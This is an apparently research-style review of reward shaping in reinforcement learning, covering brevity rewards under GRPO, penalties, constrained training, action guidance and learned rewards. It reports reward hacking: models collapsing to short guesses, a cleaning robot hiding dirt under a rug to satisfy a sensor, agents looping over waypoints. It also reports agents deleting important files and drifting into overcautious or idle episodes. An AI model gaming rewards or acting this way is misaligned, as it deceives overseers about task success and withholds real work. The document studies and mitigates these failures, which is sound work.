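The models were trained with variants of GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Li and colleagues prove that, in an averaged version of this process, the model ends up with the short guess whatever its starting policy. The proof covers any way of combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives credit for earning just one, as long as ρ and η are below 1. In the simulation, the model began with 45% worked solutions and 5% short guesses. The share of worked solutions rose at first,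 so an early accuracy check would have shown improvement, but the short guess later took over.

Giving brevity a smaller weight is the obvious fix. If a short response earns w instead of 1, the short guess beats the worked solution by

(1 − η)(w − ρ)

The weight therefore has to be below ρ, which is roughly the model's success rate when it tries to solve the problem. At w = 0.3, the model is better off trying to solve a problem it gets right half the time, but better off guessing on one it gets right 10% of the time. The success rate varies across problems and models, so a weight that suits one can be too high for another. This agrees with Li and colleagues' findings that lowering the weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

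Whether the collapse counts as reward hacking depends on how much the designers value brevity. Suppose they actually value a correct answer at 0.9 and a short one at 0.1. The worked solution is then better only if ρ is above about 0.11. For a problem the model almost never solves, these designers should prefer a quick wrong answer because it saves the reader time.

Li and colleagues' remedy rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the brevity and correctness rewards were added together. Its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness. But because all wrong answers get the same reward, the condition does not make a first correct answer easier to reach. The method therefore suits side aims such as brevity better than shaping rewards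 meant to help an untrained agent get started.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures from training runs on one or a few GPUs. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and test results drop, Verma advises checking each reward component and auditing the model's behaviour, then making the other rewards depend on a correct answer.

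When the reward is above zero but the success rate stays flat, Verma treats this as a separate problem and suggests first checking whether the model can solve the task at all. The examples come from attempts to train a model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Training became stable, but the model didn't learn to fix the bugs, and Verma concludes that a 14-billion-parameter model can't solve bugs that involve a whole code repository.

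Rewards for intermediate steps can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model gets 0.1 for editing a file, 0.1 for running the tests and 1 for repairing the bug. At first, some attempts include an edit and others don't, so the model has something to learn from. Before long, every attempt edits a file and runs the tests, earning 0.2. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the model again has nothing to learn from. It never repairs the bug, but this isn't reward hacking in Skalse's sense, because a repair would earn 1.2.

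Extra rewards also prevented some failures. Verma reports that a search agent trained only on the accuracy of its answers collapsed, while one trained with several rewards did not, and that an agent without rewards for its behaviour made too many tool calls.

### What failure reports can't measure

A single report can prove that a failure is possible and, if it describes the reward, explain why it happened. The bicycle case alone shows that rewarding progress without penalizing retreat can produce circling. But a collection of failure reports can't show how common failures are. Fifty reports of reward hacking could come from sixty projects or fifty thousand, because researchers have little reason to write up an agent that did what they expected.

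Selection can also hide failures. Verma points out that published training runs are mostly the small fraction that worked, so a search of the research literature could make shaping look safer than it is. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose projects before knowing their results, then check every trained agent against the mission objective. Li and colleagues come closer to this than a collection of anecdotes does, because they compare several models and ways of combining rewards on the same tasks. But they were studying a failure, and their second rewards were often easy to earn without solving the task.

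Small tests add another source of error. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. A team that wins half its missions on average will often win anywhere from 15 to 21 out of 36, so an apparent drop in the win rate may be due to chance instead of reward hacking.

### Whether shaping itself is at fault

Ng, Harada and Russell argued in 1999 that some well-known "bugs" in shaping arise from rewards that don't have the potential form, not from shaping itself. The argument fits the bicycle example well and would also fit the soccer player. If having the ball has a potential of 0.05, the player gains 0.05 when it gets the ball and loses 0.05 when it loses the ball, so repeated touches earn no net reward.

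The other cases fit less well. The boat received no shaping reward, because the targets were part of the game's own score, which Clark and Amodei had used as a stand-in for winning the race. Potential-based shaping would have preserved the ranking of policies under that score, so the circling boat would still have ranked near the top.

Brevity is a different case because the designers wanted short answers for their own sake. A potential-based brevity reward would have cancelled out by the end of each response, leaving no net incentive for short answers.

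## Experiments on keeping the win-or-lose result in charge

Models learned to guess because guessing still earned the brevity reward at the end of training. Designers have tried several ways to use an extra reward early in training while ensuring that the mission result determines what the team finally learns.

### Fading the shaping reward out

The simplest method, which PIES also uses, is to give the shaping reward a weight w that falls to zero during training:

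training reward = mission reward + w × shaping reward

Suppose the designers start with a penalty of 0.03 per shot and w = 1, so that plan B has a higher return than plan A. Once w falls below 0.83, the penalty per shot is less than 0.025 and plan A has the higher return again.

The final reward is correct, but the team still has to find plan A from wherever the earlier training left it. Take the five agents that must all advance, and suppose a cost has taught each of them to advance only 1% of the time. With the cost gone, an agent loses nothing by advancing, but all five advance together only once in ten billion episodes. If a single parameter sets each agent's probability p of advancing, a policy-gradient method pushes that parameter upwards by an average of

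p(1 − p) × p⁴

where p⁴ is the chance that the other four advance. At p = 0.5, the push is about 0.016. At p = 0.01, it is about 160 million times weaker, so in practice the agents stay where they are.

It therefore matters when the fading starts. Li and Shi start it once their language-model agents reliably follow the rules that the extra rewards teach. In a chain of file-handling tasks, fading the rewards protected the final success rate, while agents that kept the rewards drifted into long, overcautious episodes. In theorem proving, where the extra reward tracked progress on the proof, fading brought no benefit. Models reached 90% success in 4.4 rounds of training without fading and 5.3 with it. Fading seems to matter most when agents can earn the extra reward without getting closer to success.

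### Borrowing actions from a shaped learner

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, train two learners side by side. The auxiliary learner gets the shaped reward. The main learner gets only the mission reward, but at first it borrows most of its actions from the auxiliary learner:

1. At each step, the program carries out the auxiliary learner's action with probability ε and the main learner's action otherwise.
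2. Both learn from the same games, each using its own reward.
3. ε stays at 0.95 for a set period, then falls steadily, in most versions to zero.

The main learner didn't choose most of these actions, so it has to reweight them. If it would have attacked with probability 0.2 and the auxiliary learner attacked with probability 0.6, the attack gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third. An exact correction multiplies these ratios over the whole episode, which makes it very unstable. Over 300 steps, ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and ratios of 1.1 to about 3 × 10¹². Huang and Ontañón correct each step separately and limit the effect of extreme ratios. This makes training steadier, but the correction is no longer exact, so there is no proof that the main learner ends up with the best policy.

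They tested the method in μRTS, a small strategy game in which a player harvests resources, builds units and fights. In the hardest task, the opponent acted mostly at random. The mission reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win but 7 for every combat unit built, and smaller amounts for harvesting, attacking and approaching the enemy base.

Huang and Ontañón report the average match result over ten training runs. This average doesn't determine the win rate, because it doesn't separate wins from draws. An average of 0.52 could mean 52% wins and 48% draws, or 76% wins and 24% losses. The last column gives the range of possible win rates.

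| Training | Average match result | Possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Match result only | −0.07 ± 0.03 | 0–47% |
| Shaped reward only | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 8–54% |
| Long borrowing | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 11–56% |
| Long borrowing, skipping batches without reward | 0.52 ± 0.35 | 52–76% |
| Borrowing that never falls below half | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 40–70% |
| Short borrowing, skipping batches without reward | −0.05 ± 0.03 | 0–48% |

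The best version beat shaped training by 0.44. If the spreads are standard deviations between runs, this gain is about 3.6 times the standard error, so it is probably not luck, even though this was the best of several versions. Long borrowing alone did hardly better than shaped training. The large gain came when the main learner also skipped updates from batches in which it had received no reward. Huang and Ontañón suspect that too many such updates made the learner settle on a few actions too early, but they call the evidence for skipping inconclusive because skipping lowered scores in some other comparisons.

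Only the longer of the two borrowing schedules was enough to beat the random opponent. The short schedule kept ε at 0.95 for 800,000 steps and reduced it to zero over the next million. The long one kept ε at 0.95 for two million steps and reduced it to zero over the next seven million.

In an easier task, however, where agents had to build combat units, main learners that borrowed for longer picked up a bad habit. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested everything first because harvesting was easy to learn, and main learners on the long schedule did the same. Those on the short schedule learned to build and harvest at the same time. In one example, an agent on the short schedule had three combat units by game step 890, compared with step 1,410 for an agent trained on the shaped reward.

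A single learner commanded all the units in these tests. If five agents decided independently whether to borrow an action, all five would borrow on the same step only 3% of the time at ε = 0.5. A joint plan that needs all five would then fail, so a team should probably switch together. Action guidance also needs an auxiliary learner that sometimes wins. If a penalty for acting has led the auxiliary learner to stand still, the main learner has nothing useful to borrow.

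### Limits, fixed prices and strict rankings

Designers can also set a limit on the cost and leave it out of the objective:

maximise the probability of winning, subject to average cost ≤ d

One way to train for this is to subtract λ times the cost from the mission reward and adjust the multiplier λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the team's recent average cost and η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the team exceeds the limit and falls while the team stays below it, but it never drops below zero.

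Suppose the limit is 8 shots per episode and the team can choose only between plan A (90% wins, 12 shots) and plan B (70% wins, 4 shots). At λ = 0 the team follows plan A and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.025, the team switches to plan B and λ falls again. The best policy within the limit follows each plan half the time, which wins 80% of missions with an average of 8 shots. No fixed value of λ singles out this mixture. Below 0.025 the team exceeds the limit, above 0.025 it wins fewer missions than it could, and at exactly 0.025 every mixture has the same return.

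In a strict ranking, cost matters only when two policies win equally often.

| Rule | Policy chosen | Wins | Average shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.02 | Plan A | 90% | 12 |
| Fixed price of 0.03 | Plan B | 70% | 4 |
| At most 8 shots on average | Half A, half B | 80% | 8 |
| Winning ranked first | Plan A | 90% | 12 |

A strict ranking protects the mission objective completely, but measured win rates almost never tie, so the designers need a tolerance. If they treat a difference of two percentage points as a tie, plan C (88% wins, 9 shots) replaces plan A. To apply the tolerance, they have to measure win rates accurately, and telling 88% from 90% takes roughly 2,000 episodes per policy.

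A limit also works better than a fixed penalty early in training. A fixed penalty can push an untrained team to stop firing entirely, while an adjusted multiplier λ starts to fall once the average number of shots is below 8. But if λ has already climbed high, the team may stop firing before λ returns to zero, and it then has the same trouble recovering as a team whose penalty has been faded out.

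The data-harvesting team described earlier learned faster with an adjusted penalty than with a large fixed one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) draws on the same theory but keeps the multiplier at 2 throughout, so its experiment tests a fixed penalty.

A single simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up a patch or covering it. The true result is the number of patches delivered to the bin, which the robot never receives in training. Osei's fix gives the robot a penalty of 1 each time it covers dirt and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end, and subtracts these penalties from the reward after scaling them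 by a multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, covering a patch earns 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than leaving it alone.

| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty worked as intended on covering, but the evidence is limited to one final run of each robot on one layout. The penalized robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot drifted back towards delivering nothing despite the penalty. The demonstrations may therefore explain much of the result.

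Osei also proves that in this grid the sensor's gains always equal deliveries plus costs. For the penalized robot, the figures are 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the cost of 1 means it was still holding a load at the end, although Osei describes the final policy as free of abandonment. The other robot's figures are also inconsistent, because its final reading of 23 implies three cleared cells, while the accounting lists two.

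If a program stopped the robot after K violations, the same equation would guarantee that deliveries never fell more than K below the sensor's gains. Osei hasn't tested this hard limit, and a robot that does nothing would satisfy the guarantee with zero gains and zero deliveries.

The robot can learn only from its sensor, whereas a team usually knows whether it won. For cases where the true result is hidden, Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the visible reward.

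### Penalties for breaking rules

Li and Shi combine a task reward with penalties for specific forbidden actions. They train language-model agents with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails, the task rewards tie and the model learns nothing from them.

A penalty can break this tie. Suppose four attempts fail and one of them receives a penalty of 0.4 for deleting an important file. The average reward is −0.1, so that attempt is 0.3 below average and the other three are 0.1 above it. Training makes the deletion less likely, but it also makes the other three attempts more likely, even if the agent did nothing in one of them. Li and Shi reduce this side effect by applying the penalty to the offending action instead of the whole attempt.

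They give four rules for penalties:

- Penalize a specific action that a program can check, such as deleting a database, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
- Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
- Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct alternative, if necessary by showing it examples, and don't let another model judge whether it complied.

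Koenig's penalty on every step breaks the first rule but works because the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. A language-model agent can usually stop before reaching the goal, so it could avoid further penalties by giving up.

On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five runs. The agents also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they hadn't become passive. But they completed only 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% without the penalty. Both rates are too low to show how the penalty would affect a competent agent.

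The ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, show how easily a penalty can fail:

- In theorem proving, a penalty alone led to the inaction trap. With a credit for progress added, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached 100% success.
- In the file-handling tasks, agents needed twice as many episodes when the program added the penalties and credits into one total instead of attaching them to individual actions. A cost on every step, the closest test of a plain action cost, also slowed learning.
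- In airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made agents stop making risky calls altogether, and training collapsed within a few rounds. The method normally keeps the task reward, so inaction seems possible even when success still pays.

More relevant rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, removed the collapse in the airline test. Even then, agents did no better on average than those trained on the task reward alone.

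In another test, an agent had to request access before it could write to a protected file, but it got no signal when a write failed. The untrained model never requested access, so every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero. With a single demonstration, training reached perfect success on new examples. A team that has never won by coordinating is in a similar position, and demonstrating one joint success may help it more than adjusting the penalties in any way.

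Some of this advice should carry over to teams. A penalty for firing on a teammate fits the rules well, because a program can detect friendly fire and a team can win without it. A penalty on every shot doesn't fit, because the team has to fire to win. Li and Shi's results support narrow penalties for misconduct but give little support for general penalties on actions. Li and Shi also didn't test whether agents that learn together would respond the same way. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for its customers, and the two haven't yet tested the method on live calls.

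### Learning the shaping reward from mission results

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace the handmade shaping reward with a neural network that learns to score each agent's actions. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn from the network's current scores instead of the original reward. In the second, the program takes pairs of recorded segments of play and checks which one earned more of the original reward. If the network's scores for the two segments add up to S₁ and S₂, it predicts that the first is better with probability

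e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

The program then adjusts the network to make the correct ranking more likely. With totals of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the network gives the first segment a 57% chance of being better. If the first segment was better, training widens the gap between the totals.

Abboud and Gal prove that, with the other agents' policies fixed, an agent's best responses stay the same if the learned reward ranks all of that agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the original reward. If the two rankings match for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the Nash equilibria also stay the same. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result and that the other agents act without randomness, since their random choices would make the results of an agent's actions random.

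Without this assumption, a learned reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still favor the wrong choice. Suppose a loss is worth 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. An attack that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.6, which is better than a guaranteed draw. A learned reward of 0, 0.9 and 1 keeps the same order but makes the draw better than the attack.

A mission with only two outcomes avoids this problem. To match the original ranking exactly, all wins must have the same learned total, and all losses must share a single lower total. The expected learned reward then increases with the probability of winning, even when outcomes are partly random. But this condition is hard to meet for a network that receives only one agent's observations, because the result also depends on what the teammates do.

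The experiments used simulated agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded 20 × 20 grid. Each agent earned 0.01 for every waypoint it reached on the route to its goal, and received the accumulated reward every 20 steps. This is a delayed reward for progress, not a win-or-lose result. The network learned from 16-step segments, about a fifth of which would contain no reward if they started at random times.

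The table shows results for agents that learned without a shared critic. Abboud and Gal averaged the rewards over ten training runs. The last two columns show goals per 256-step episode for the whole team, converted from Abboud and Gal's measure of goals reached.

| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, distance potential | Reward, ARMS | ARMS goals, low exploration | ARMS goals, high exploration |
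|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

When trained with low exploration, ARMS earned far more reward than either alternative, but the resulting agents reached almost no goals. They had learned to move back and forth over the same waypoint, collecting a reward about half the time. Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop in which the agents repeated a narrow set of movements, the network learned only from those movements, and its scores then led the agents to keep repeating them.

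A much larger bonus for random exploration broke the loop, but the team of 32 still reached less than one goal per agent. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average for 8 agents.

The waypoint reward is partly responsible, because agents earned it by moving back and forth. Even a network that ranked segments perfectly by that reward would have favoured this behaviour. Ranking segments by wins would remove the incentive, but if a team has never won, all its segments tie and the network can't learn which are better.

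With high exploration, ARMS agents had fewer collisions on 50 unfamiliar maps. Teams of 32 averaged 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the distance potential. Abboud and Gal also conclude that ARMS agents complete tasks more often than agents trained with the alternatives, but they give figures for goals reached only for ARMS.

### Written instructions as potentials

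In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn a sentence into a potential using CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a text. Their program draws the current state of a simulated football match, and CLIP compares the image with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The potential is the closeness of the fit, and it drops to zero at the end of the match.

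After every 50 rounds of training, a larger model uses a replay to choose the next instruction from a prepared list. If the instruction changes only between matches, the shaping rewards still cancel within each match, unlike in the tunnel experiments, where agents changed potentials partway through an episode.

Ma and colleagues trained teams of 11 players against scripted opponents for about 28 million steps, with a mission reward only for goals. Against the easy opponent, their vision-based method took longer to reach its final level than most of the alternatives but ended with a higher win rate. They attribute the delay to the time players spent learning formations and passing. Against the hard opponent, three other methods stopped improving after about 15 million steps, including one that used a potential based on how dangerous each ball position had been at the 2018 World Cup. In the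 teams that stopped improving, one player dribbled towards goal while the others wandered to the edge of the pitch. The vision-based teams kept improving and finished with a clearly higher win rate.

Because the paper compares actual win rates, it gives more direct evidence about a mission than the ARMS experiments do. The results show how much a potential can influence play without changing the best policies. Teams with a fixed attacking instruction took many shots, while teams told to dribble completed many passes. The designer's choice of instruction therefore influences which style the team learns, and the proof does not guarantee that this style wins most often.

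A goal reward also differs slightly from the mission objective. A team that wins one match 6–0 and loses two matches 1–0 has a better goal difference than a team that wins three matches by one goal each.

### How to test a shaped team

The ARMS results show that agents can roughly double their reward and still reach almost no goals, so designers should report mission success separately from the training reward. For a win-or-lose mission, they should count wins, losses, draws and timeouts, because similar average match results can come from very different win rates.

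An unshaped team needs the same measurements and help as the shaped team. If only the shaped team gets demonstrations or extra training, as in Osei's comparison, the designers can't tell what the shaping contributed. They also need several training runs of each version. Li and Shi saw a 2.4-fold speed-up in a single early run, but when they repeated the same set-up, the shaped model was slower. Playing thousands of matches with one trained team measures that team precisely but doesn't show how the next training run will turn out.

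Varying the penalty shows how much room for error the designers have. In Osei's grid, the robot earns 1 from the sensor for covering dirt, so by the simplest calculation it should stop doing so once the penalty multiplier passes 1. Training at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would test that prediction, while training only at 2 can't show where behaviour changes. In a larger mission, the designers won't know the threshold in advance, so they need to test a wider range of penalties and watch for the point where wins start to fall.

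They should also count idle episodes, using a definition set beforehand, such as no shots fired and no movement towards the target. Activity alone isn't a sign of success. When Li and Shi trained a small model to repair software, extra rewards raised its productive actions from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but it still fixed essentially no bugs.

The share of idle episodes is most informative alongside the win rate. Suppose two teams each win half their missions, but the first is idle in 5% of episodes and the second in 45%. When they act, the first team wins 53% of the time and the second wins 91%. The first team probably needs better tactics, while the second may only need a lower action cost. Before lowering it, the designers should check whether the second team stays idle mainly in missions it would have lost anyway, for example by running both teams from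 the same starting positions.
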